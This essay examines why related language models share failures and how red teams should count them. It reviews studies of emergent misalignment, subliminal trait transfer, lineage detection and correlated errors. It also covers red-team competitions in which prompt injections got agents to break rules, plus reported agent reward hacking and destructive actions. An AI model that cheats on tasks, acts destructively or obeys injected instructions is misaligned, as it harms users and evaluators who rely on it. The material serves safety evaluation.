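A descendant can fail a test that its base model passes. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

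*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured how large the change can be. The original model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts at a standard set of questions. A version fine-tuned on bad advice in one narrow field gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time on a wider set.

Nadaf's results suggest that if three companies each cause this failure with different data, the failures have more in common than counting them as three independent origins implies. He examined three models that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same Qwen model, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. Fine-tuning had shifted all three models' internal activity in nearly the same direction. The similarity between the shifts was 0.90, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.11 for randomly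 generated adapters.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found a similar overlap in a smaller Qwen model fine-tuned separately on the same three kinds of advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the components through which a model draws on earlier words, by how far each one moved the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. If each top five were drawn at random, the expected number of heads in common would be about 0.001. All the selected heads were in the same six layers, but if the draws were limited to the 96 heads in those layers, the expected number would still be only about 0.01.

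When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output, misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one. Replacing random heads from the same layers changed the rates by at most about five percentage points. The test used only nine prompts, and all three models had the same training recipe and random seed, which may have made them more alike than three companies' models would be.

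Nadaf then looked for the shared structure in the original model. He had it process the same text under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded which internal directions changed. He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking those directions. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left them at 27.5%. Amplifying the directions in the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. So the original model already contained something that fine-tuning on bad advice could activate, although it would have passed an ordinary test. The result comes from a single model, and blocking the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow task, so the method is not yet a practical repair.

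In an experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, the base model largely determined the direction of a cognitive bias that it barely showed before instruction tuning. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored 0.04 before tuning and −0.32 afterwards, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction datasets, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help to predict its alignment scores afterwards.

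These failures fall between inherited and new. People can inherit a predisposition to a disease and fall ill separately, and a geneticist would record both facts. A tester could likewise report three origins and one suspected predisposition. Engineers need both findings because each of the three models needs its own repair now, while a change to the base model might prevent future cases.

A pass on the base model is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it first seemed. A stronger check, following Itzhak's design, would be to fine-tune the suspect base model and an unrelated one on the same data, with several seeds each, and compare how often the failure appears. If it appears equally often in both, the data probably caused it.

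### Traits that pass between relatives

A model can also pick up a failure from a sibling. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes and extends work by Cloud and colleagues, who discovered this kind of transfer with harmless traits. They gave one model, the teacher, a liking for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student acquired the same liking, an effect they named subliminal learning. It did not occur when teacher and student came from separate starting points, and they gave a theoretical reason. When two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate any of the other's outputs tends to move all its weights towards the other's, including those behind unrelated traits.

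Tang and her co-authors found that the effect does not occur only between relatives, so it is not a strict test of kinship. They used small models called Pythia, some of which had started from the same random weights but seen their training text in a different order. They trained many students with a variety of settings, and counted a run as a clear success if the student favoured the animal more than every student in a control group did.

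| What teacher and student shared | Clear successes | Median rise in the animal's probability, among successes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect was far stronger when the teacher and student shared a base model, but it also occurred without one. With another method, in which the student learned from the teacher's full table of probabilities for the next word, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

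Other teams have found the effect less consistent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports no transfer in either direction between two larger models, OLMo and Qwen, for cats, dogs or tigers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the original effect but finds almost no effect in Ministral, even when teacher and student are the same. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so the disagreement may be due to training settings.

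Nief's team also found that a trait can be present and go unnoticed. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the background instruction used in its training. Without that instruction, it named wolves in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% for an untrained model. Red-teamers who test each model under its own developer's instructions could therefore see a transmitted failure in one sibling and miss it in another.

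None of these studies transmitted a weakness to jailbreaks, which may be harder to pass on than a preference for wolves. But developers routinely train models on text written by other models, often ones with the same base. If a failure did spread this way, sibling models would match more often, so a θ estimated from test results would account for it. A count of origins would miss it, as with distillation, because a family tree of weights does not record which model wrote another's training data.

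## Errors shared across publicly available models

A red team that downloads thirty models, or pays to query them, often has to work out which ones are related, whereas researchers who train their own models already know. The red team also has to ask how much relatedness matters among publicly available models, because unrelated models may still make the same mistakes.

### Finding a model's relatives

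Developers' statements about their own models are the easiest evidence to collect. Hugging Face lets a developer tag a model with the name of its parent, and Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from those tags. The tags are optional, and Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that nobody verifies them.

Other details in these records change quickly from one generation to the next. Laufer's team found that the licence differed between parent and child in 15% of cases and the stated task in 23%. Most licence changes run in one direction, with 84% following a single ordering of the twenty most common licences, roughly from restrictive to permissive. These changes are too directional to be the chance drift that the sampling formula for θ assumes.

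A model's weights are much better evidence of descent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on the fact that a network's hidden units, the small components inside each layer, can be shuffled along with their connections without changing the model's output. If two models began from separate random weights, similar units would therefore be in the same positions only by chance, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks how many pairs are in matching positions. Every order is equally likely if the models began separately, so the test gives an exact probability of finding such a close alignment by chance.

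Zhu and her co-authors tried this on 21 models that share the architecture of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them. It worked even for Llemma, whose developers had continued training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than a third of the original amount. A second version of the test still works if someone shuffles the units to hide a model's origin, but its probabilities are no longer exact. This version also identified which layers of one Llama model had been used in a smaller one.

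Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they began from separate random weights, even if they were trained on the same data or one learned to imitate the other (distillation). This definition is close to identity by descent and, like a family tree, misses the dependence that distillation creates.

Many commercial developers keep their weights secret, so outsiders can compare their models only by output. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) does this with a method borrowed from population genetics. It treats a prompt as a gene, the text that follows as an allele, and each model as a population, because a model may continue the same prompt differently each time. The allele is the first four characters of the continuation, because different models split words into different tokens. The prompts are lines of mathematics or computer code that break off partway. A prompt such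 as "May the force be with" would not help tell models apart, since every model would continue it with "you". The recommended setting is 128 prompts with 32 continuations of each.

If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities with which two models produce each allele, their similarity is

*S* = Σ*P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ*P*₁² × Σ*P*₂²)

where the sums run over all alleles and prompts. The distance between the models is −log *S*, a formula that geneticists call Nei's distance. Its ingredients are familiar from the estimator for θ. The top of the fraction measures how often one continuation from each model would match, and the bottom how often two continuations from the same model would. Suppose that after a certain prompt one model writes "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20%, while another writes each half the time. Continuations from the two models match 50% of the time. The first model matches itself 68% of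 the time and the second 50%. The similarity is 0.5/√(0.68 × 0.5), or 0.86, and the distance is 0.15.

Yax and his co-authors applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. It correctly rebuilt the family tree of five descendants of the open model Mistral 7B and mostly grouped the rest by family. But it also placed the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families near one another, which the researchers attribute to training on versions of the same scrape of the web. A short distance can therefore come from shared data instead of shared descent. Chat services cause another problem because they wrap each prompt in extra text, so the first four characters they return may be the start of a polite reply rather than a continuation of the prompt.

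Nei's distance is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish parent from child. Ogawa's team tells them apart by using the probabilities that models assign to text. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, and the model's descendants keep some of that gain. For each possible parent and child, the team compares the two models' probabilities on examples from several tasks. If the supposed child shows a gain over the supposed parent on exactly one task, that suggests a direct parent, while gains on two or more suggest a grandparent or earlier ancestor. A loss on any task suggests that the supposed parent is really a descendant or belongs to another branch. An algorithm then finds the family tree that best fits all the comparisons.

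On 25 small trees that Ogawa and colleagues had grown themselves, this method identified the right parent for 74% of models when it used the actual training examples, and for 56% when it used other examples from the same tasks. Guessing that every model descends directly from the base model would be right 32% of the time. Comparing weights recovered every link in every tree, but didn't show which of the two linked models was the parent. A red team that has the weights can be fairly confident about which models are related, but one that can only query the models through a paid service will make many mistakes.

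### Same architecture, same mistakes?

In the largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured error agreement, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Most questions had ten options, so models picking wrong answers at random would agree 12.7% of the time. The average was 42.3%, and all 60,726 pairs agreed more often than they would by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the average was 60%, against 33% by chance.

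A few pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. A Llama model that can process images and the text-only model it came from, or a close relative of that model, did so 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 3,000 questions, or 22% of the total, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of them. Kim and his co-authors knew of no publicly stated connection between these two models. Whatever the reason for the agreement, a tester should count such a pair as one model.

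The researchers fitted a regression to all the pairs of models on the first leaderboard to see what makes errors coincide. Two otherwise average models with different architectures and developers had an error agreement of 0.398. A shared architecture added 0.076 and a shared developer added 0.066. Architecture, developer, accuracy, size and a few other features together explained about a third of the variation in agreement between pairs. Each model appears in 348 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the evidence is weaker than their number suggests.

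### Two values of θ from one dataset

These figures allow a rough calculation of θ, which Kim and colleagues did not attempt. Models with the same architecture have an error agreement of 0.398 + 0.076, or 0.474. If the reference population is models with other architectures, then

θ = (0.474 − 0.398) / (1 − 0.398) = 0.13

If it is random guessing, then

θ = (0.474 − 0.127) / (1 − 0.127) = 0.40

The gap arises because θ measures relatedness against a reference population, as with the Inuit. Models with different architectures agree far more often than random guessers do, and the first calculation treats that agreement as background. Measured against random guessing, models with different architectures have a θ of 0.31. The three values are consistent, since 1 − 0.40 equals (1 − 0.13) × (1 − 0.31).

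Suppose that twenty models all get the same question wrong. Kish's formula then shows how many independent wrong answers their choices are worth.

| Models | Reference population | θ | Twenty wrong answers count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | Other architectures | 0.13 | about 6 |
| Same architecture | Random guessing | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Different architectures | Random guessing | 0.31 | 2.9 |

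Most of what the models have in common is unrelated to architecture. Replacing twenty models of one architecture with twenty of different architectures would raise the count only from 2.3 to 2.9.

Sharing an architecture is also a poor proxy for sharing a base model. In this dataset, a model's architecture is the name of the software class that runs it. The class for Llama also covers models from the Falcon, DeepSeek and Yi families, whose developers trained them separately. Conversely, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium appears under one class and two models named as derivatives of it appear under another. Both kinds of mislabelling probably make the effect of a shared architecture smaller than that of a shared base model, so the θ of 0.13 is likely to be too low for models that share a base model.

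### Better models agree more on their errors

More accurate models had higher error agreement. On the first leaderboard, agreement was about 0.05 higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. When both were two standard deviations more accurate, it was 0.14 higher, nearly twice the effect of a shared architecture. On the second leaderboard, one standard deviation added 0.14, compared with 0.02 for a shared developer.

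Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Simple agreement would be a misleading measure, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, however different their errors are. Their measure, CAPA, adjusts for accuracy and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that split their probability almost evenly between B and C count as similar even if one picks B and the other C. The study isn't fully separate evidence, because it too used predictions from a Hugging Face leaderboard.

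Accurate models may share errors partly because of the questions, and not only because the models are converging on one way of thinking. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on hard ones, where one wrong option may be especially convincing. If the official answer to a question is mistaken, accurate models will also be marked wrong together for giving the correct answer. Kim's team acknowledges that existing measures, including its own and CAPA, treat all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct than others.

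Shared judgments can matter a lot in practice, whatever their cause. In one simulation by Kim and colleagues, twenty employers each used a different language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Five or six independent models would have left out about the same share. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% may include correct rejections as well as shared errors.

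### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli tested whether people can avoid shared errors by choosing models from different developers. His nine AI judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones, and sharing a developer explained very little of the overlap in their errors. One pair of judges came from OpenAI and another from Meta. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within these pairs, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three pairs with the most strongly correlated errors all combined models from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56).

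Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges, equivalent to 1.93 independent ones, slightly fewer than the full panel. Seven judges with the original panel's average correlation would have been equivalent to 2.09, so part of the drop came from having fewer judges. The rest came from choosing the best ones, whose errors fell on the same hard items. By Kish's formula, those seven had an average correlation of 0.44, the same as the two pairs from a single developer.

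A shared developer mattered more when the judges had to decide which of two chatbot answers was better. On that task, pairs of judges from the same developer had a correlation 0.11 higher than other pairs. With other developers' models as the reference population, that gives a θ of about 0.19, compared with 0.08 on the original task. Both values are rough, and each rests on two pairs. They are at least consistent with Kim's data, in which a shared developer or architecture has a modest effect on top of a large background level of shared errors.

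Kohli's human data are a more sensible baseline than random guessing, since people also fall for plausible wrong answers. On the original task, he estimated that ten people labelling the same items were equivalent to 5.79 independent people, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 between their errors. Measured against people, the nine models have a θ of (0.39 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08), or 0.34. This is approximate because Kohli drew the ten labels from a pool instead of following particular people, but it agrees with his shuffling test, in which difficulty for humans explained little of the models' correlation.

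Shared errors are most dangerous in practice when all the judges agree. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

### Does measured kinship predict shared errors?

Tieman and Markou put this question most directly, by comparing a PhyloLM distance with shared wrong answers. They start from the questions that at least one of two models got wrong, and work out the proportion on which both gave the same wrong answer. They then adjust it for what they would expect by chance:

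κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

κ has the same form as θ. Its expected value comes partly from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincide, so κ is in effect a θ for one pair with the rest of the sample as its reference population, although Tieman and Markou do not describe it that way. In an invented example, two models are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent, at least one would be wrong on 36% of questions and both on 4%, which is one-ninth of the 36%. If other models' wrong answers coincide half the time, the expected value is half of one-ninth, or 0.056. An observed value of 0.25 would then give a κ of 0.21.

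If relatives tend to make the same mistakes, κ should fall as the distance between two models grows. On ten benchmarks, with accuracy held constant, the average correlation between PhyloLM distance and κ was +0.017, indistinguishable from zero. A model with unusual errors will look different from every other model, related or not, so the researchers then removed each model's own typical level from the comparison. The correlation became −0.086. This was in the expected direction, and the confidence interval excluded zero, but the correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how the pairs rank.

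Yax's team found that PhyloLM distances predict benchmark scores quite well, with an average correlation of 0.68 between predicted and actual scores, even for families left out when fitting the prediction. But two models can have the same score and fail on different questions, so a distance that predicts a model's score doesn't necessarily predict which questions it gets wrong.

A different distance, also calculated from output alone, did much better. Tieman and Markou collected up to 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts unrelated to the benchmarks. They compressed the answers with ordinary file-compression software, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with similar structure take up less room when compressed together than separately. They compared the result with that for the same texts with their bytes shuffled, to remove the effects of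 length and character frequency.

In the version that removes each model's typical level, this distance had an average correlation of −0.317 with shared wrong answers. The correlation hardly changed when the researchers held PhyloLM distance constant. It varied widely between benchmarks, from −0.68 on a very hard academic exam to slightly above zero on a test of reasoning about simple situations. When the researchers chose the panels of five models with the highest Vendi score, a related measure of the effective number of distinct members, wrong majority answers fell from 12.7 to 11.4 per 100 questions.

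The compression distance best predicted shared mistakes in this study, but it does not measure ancestry. Two models might structure their answers alike because they share a base model, because their developers fine-tuned them on similar conversations, or because one learned from the other's output. Nobody had established what caused the resemblance. The compression distance also correlated only weakly with PhyloLM distance, at 0.10 to 0.30 depending on the version.

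The poor result for PhyloLM is not strong evidence against ancestry as a source of shared errors either. Eight of the 38 models were no longer available, so the comparison covered only 30. Tieman and Markou also had to query the models through chat services, which Yax and colleagues had warned would distort the measure. When they replaced the mathematical prompts with their own, the new PhyloLM distances had a correlation of only 0.60 with the old ones. A measure of ancestry this noisy would predict shared errors badly even if ancestry strongly affected them.

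### Is ancestry the wrong thing to correct for?

A sceptic could use these studies to argue that a correction based on ancestry corrects for the wrong thing. Suppose a red team tests GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A family tree would show three separate lineages, so the team would count three independent models. But if their failures were as closely correlated as their errors in Kohli's study, the three would count as only 1.4 independent models. By the same calculation, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini would also count as 1.4. On this evidence, adding a model from another company can be no better than adding one from the same company.

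These samples contain few close relatives, so they can't show how similar close relatives' errors are. Two of Kohli's 36 pairs came from the same developer, and models of different sizes from one developer need not share a base model. Tieman and Markou's 38 models came from 20 providers. In the experiments on copies that split late in training, which did include close relatives, values of θ were above 0.6 for predicting text.

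This reply works for Kohli and for Tieman and Markou, but not for Kim's study. The researchers started with the 500 most accurate models on the leaderboard and allowed up to five from each person who fine-tunes other people's models. The sample includes dozens of models with the size and architecture of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and many have "Qwen" in their names. It therefore probably contains many siblings, but the regression groups them with every other pair that runs on the same software, much as the Brazilian DNA study at first treated all pairs as members of one subpopulation.

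The average could hide a much larger increase among true siblings. Suppose, as an invented example, that only one in five same-architecture pairs were true siblings, and the other four were no more alike than models with different architectures. To produce an average increase of 0.076, the siblings' error agreement would have to be 0.38 above the background. Their θ, measured against other models, would be 0.63 instead of 0.13. If half the pairs were siblings, θ would be 0.25.

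Kim and colleagues have published their data and code, so a researcher could estimate θ directly for descendants of public base models, at least for wrong answers in exams, without collecting new answers from the models. The researcher would sort the models by the parents their developers name, check the doubtful cases with Zhu's test on the weights, and calculate error agreement separately for siblings, for unrelated models that share an architecture, and for all other models. The value of θ might be different for jailbreaks.

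Even a high θ for siblings would answer only half of the sceptic's objection. θ, measured against other models, is the right quantity for deciding whether twenty descendants inherited a flaw. But it leaves out whatever all lineages share, as in the three-lineage campaign, so it can't show how much to trust a pass by models from five separate lineages.

Tieman and Markou suspect that the background comes from similar training data, architectures and methods, and possibly from distillation. To allow for it, a tester has to measure it by running the same attacks on models from many lineages and calculating how their failures correlate. Ancestry is still useful in that calculation because it shows which models the tester should group together before comparing groups, so that forty versions of Qwen are not counted as forty independent models.

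## How red-team campaigns and vulnerability registers count failures

Public red-team competitions already test models from many developers at once, and their organisers publish the results. But the organisers mostly count successful attacks, and a single weakness can produce thousands of them.

### What counts as an attempt, and as a success

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run large competitions with the UK AI Security Institute and leading developers. Participants win prizes for getting AI agents (models that can use tools such as email or a web browser) to break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a month-long competition in spring 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the first round of a recurring competition, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) dates to the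 last quarter of 2025. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site of test results, gives totals for a third competition in November 2026.

| Competition | Models | Attempts | Successes | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 22 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | 3.4% |
| Late 2025 | 13 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |
| November 2026 | 26 | 5.7 million | 157,308 | 2.8% |

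The rates in the last column are not directly comparable because the organisers did not all count attempts in the same way. In November 2026, every message from a participant counted as an attempt, so someone who succeeded with the tenth message had made ten attempts. In late 2025, an attempt was one interaction with the agent. The spring 2025 organisers preferred to divide successes by user sessions, which gave an average success rate of 12.7%.

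The number of successes depends just as much on how they are counted. In the spring 2025 competition, every model broke its rules at least once in each of the 44 scenarios. That makes 62,000 failures if each successful attack counts, 968 if each combination of model and scenario counts once, and 44 if each scenario counts once. Prizes depended partly on the number of successes, so participants had a good reason to repeat whatever worked.

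Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates only when the text, target model and scenario were all identical. Under that rule, an attack with one extra comma counts as a new success, and so does the same text sent to a second model. The researchers noticed that some participants kept reusing one strategy, but wrote that the right way to remove such repeats was unclear and left them in.

For every model in that competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. The models therefore stayed vulnerable throughout, but participants did not necessarily keep finding new weaknesses. They would have produced the same pattern by finding one reliable weakness and using it all week. A count of distinct weaknesses would probably level off as the easy ones ran out.

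### How often an attack works on a second model

To find out how widely failures recur, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models from the competition and two others. Three of the original models and one of the added ones could not process images, so the team ran only 2,449 attacks on those four. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, the most vulnerable model, and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, the least.

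Recurrence also depended on which model an attack had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The sampling formula can't produce this asymmetry, because it gives all the models in a group the same failure rate and so predicts the same recurrence in both directions. A tester comparing a strong model with a weak one needs a separate failure rate for each before measuring how much their failures have in common.

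These rates probably overstate how many failures models share, because every attack in the sample had already beaten at least one model, and participants could adapt a strategy that worked on one model to another. On the other hand, attacks did not always work again even on the model they had originally beaten. For the Claude and GPT models, the rerun success rate was at least 50%. If a model repeats its own failure only half the time, a 50% success rate on its sibling may be as close a match as the test can show.

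In the spring 2025 competition, models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 as an example and reports that GPT-4.5 is about ten times larger, so it is very unlikely to be a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o. The two may fail alike because their developer trained them on similar data or in similar ways.

### One developer, very different rates

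Models from the same developer can also behave very differently. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures reward hacking, or cheating on a task to get a passing score. It tests each agent on 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

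Google has not said publicly whether these models share a base model, but the rates alone limit how closely their failures can correlate. Even if Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in every run in which Gemini 4 Neon did, it also cheated in so many others that the correlation between their results would be only 0.23. For Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.62. Gray Swan does not report correlations, and the true ones could be much lower. If Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon do share a base model, later training has changed their tendency to cheat so much that a tester gains nearly as much from testing both as from testing two unrelated models.

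The rates are imprecise. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and that the interval around Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. This interval is too wide to distinguish Claude Opus 5.5's rate from Gemini 4 Neon's with much confidence, but the gap between 8.0% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise.

The tracker counts a run once even if the agent cheats three times in it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a monitor that labels single actions as well as whole runs, so its data could be used to count either. The institute treats its totals as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating.

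### Sorting findings into kinds

The usual way to identify failure modes is to group similar findings. Both of Gray Swan's papers use software that turns the text of each successful attack into a list of numbers and scores how similar any two lists are, with 1 for a perfect match. The software links two attacks if their score exceeds a cut-off, and all attacks connected by a chain of links form a cluster.

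The first paper used a cut-off of 0.9 and the second used 0.8, which can greatly change the number of clusters. Suppose attack A has a similarity of 0.85 to B, B has 0.85 to C, and A has only 0.7 to C. With a cut-off of 0.8, all three form one cluster, even though A and C are not similar enough to be linked directly. With a cut-off of 0.9, each attack is its own cluster.

Dziemian and colleagues report five clusters that each worked in at least three scenarios. The largest contained 63 nearly identical attacks, which succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. These count as 63 successes under the exact-text rule but as one under the clustering rule. Three of the five clusters had an average similarity below 0.85 and would probably have split under the earlier cut-off.

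Four of those clusters each came from a single participant. Nine models can fail on almost the same text because one person tried a favourite attack on all of them, even if the models have no common ancestor. The models must share some weakness for the attack to work, but the list of successes reflects that person's habits more than how often the weakness occurs. Clustering text also groups attacks rather than faults, since two very different prompts could exploit the same fault in a model, and one prompt could succeed against two models for different reasons.

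Sorting failures by kind of harm can count one event more than once, because an event can belong to several categories. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents of AI agent misbehavior that users reported in public posts. Each incident can have several labels, such as "destructive actions" and "overeagerness", so the category totals add up to 4,902.

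The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng proposed in 2022, does without a cut-off. Tieman and Markou used it to choose varied panels of models, but it works equally well on findings. The tester makes a table of the similarity between every pair, divides each entry by the number of findings, and calculates the table's eigenvalues. These are a standard set of numbers from linear algebra, and here they add up to one, like the shares of different groups in a population. If λ stands for each share, the score is

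exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

For two findings with a similarity of 0.8, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.38. The score would be 2 if the findings had nothing in common and 1 if they were identical.

Duplicate findings can nearly hide a rare failure in the Vendi score. If nineteen findings are identical and the twentieth is completely different, there are two kinds of failure, but the score is only 1.22. That is reasonable as a measure of how varied the findings are, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know how many things to repair. For that purpose, the tester should merge exact copies first, which raises the score to 2.

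One variant of the score takes the reciprocal of the sum of the squared shares. For *n* findings that all have the same similarity *s* to one another, a little algebra turns this into

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*s*²)

This is Kish's formula for the effective number of models, with *s*² in place of θ, so twenty findings with a similarity of 0.8 count as 1.5. But θ is the correlation between models' results, while *s* is whatever similarity the tester chose to measure, often between pieces of text. Two attacks whose wording is 80% alike may not succeed on the same models, so a tester can't use the square of a text similarity as θ.

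### Failures nobody has seen yet

Clusters and Vendi scores describe failures that have already been found. Statisticians use the rare ones to estimate how many have not been found. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It equals the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a team has 50 findings and four failure modes have appeared only once, the chance that the next finding will be a new mode is about 4/50, or 8%.

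Related models can make this estimate too low, because they repeat one another's failures and make a weakness found in only one lineage look common. In the invented campaign with three lineages, twelve models produced 28 findings in six failure modes. Every mode appeared in at least two models, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero, and the team would conclude that it had nothing left to find. If the team instead counts each mode once per lineage, there are ten appearances, and four of the modes appear in only one lineage, so the estimate becomes 4/10, or 40%.

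The ecologist and statistician Anne Chao devised a related estimate of the number of unseen kinds. If a team has examined *t* units, *a* kinds appeared in exactly one unit and *b* in exactly two, then the number still unseen is at least about

((*t* − 1)/*t*) × *a*(*a* − 1) / (2(*b* + 1))

With the twelve models as units, *a* is zero, so the estimate is zero. With the three lineages as units, *a* is four and *b* is zero, so the team should expect at least four more failure modes. If the team's next model is another descendant of A, B or C, the team will probably see few new failure modes. If the team is about to test a fourth lineage, the higher estimate is more relevant, although three lineages are far too few to make it precise.

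Capture–recapture has the same weakness. Suppose one team finds 20 failure modes, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's modes. If it has also found half of all modes, the total is 30, or 20 × 15/10. Now suppose both teams tested descendants of the same base model, and this raises the overlap to 14. The estimate falls to 21, even though there may be just as many modes left to find. Teams that copy attacks from the same public sources would make the same error even when testing unrelated models.

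Defining failure modes more narrowly raises these estimates, because more modes then appear only once. Under the exact-text rule of the late 2025 competition, nearly every success would count as a new kind of failure, and a Good–Turing estimate would put the chance that the next success is also new close to 100%. All these methods also assume that observations are roughly random draws, but red-teamers pursue whatever worked last time. The estimates are therefore better for comparing two ways of counting than for deciding that a model is safe.

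### One number for each software flaw

Software security has a working method for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) register gives each publicly known vulnerability a shared identifier. NIST describes vetting a report in two steps, first deciding how many vulnerabilities it contains and then which are eligible.

The register's main test is whether two flaws are independently fixable, meaning that one could be fixed without fixing the other. The CVE Program (2016) proposed this test to replace counting by type of vulnerability. The current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect in August 2026. The table lists the rules most relevant to related products.

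| Situation | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| Two flaws are independently fixable | Two |
| It is unclear whether they are | One |
| Several products share the vulnerable code | One |
| Several products have the flaw but do not share the code | One each |
| It is unclear whether they share the code | One each |
| Products rely on a design that has no safe use | One |
| Products misuse a design that does have a safe use | One each |

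The rule on shared code comes close to counting independent origins. The first invented campaign, with its role-play prompt and three data leaks, had five origins. If inherited weights count as shared code, the campaign also gets five identifiers, two for the role-play weakness and three for the leaks. But someone could argue that the customer-service transcripts behind the leaks are a flawed product that nobody can train on safely. One identifier would then cover all three leaks, and the campaign would get three in total.

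A CVE record must also list at least one affected product. The register can therefore count flaws separately from the products they affect, which most red-team totals do not do. A record for the role-play weakness could list all twenty descendants of A under one identifier.

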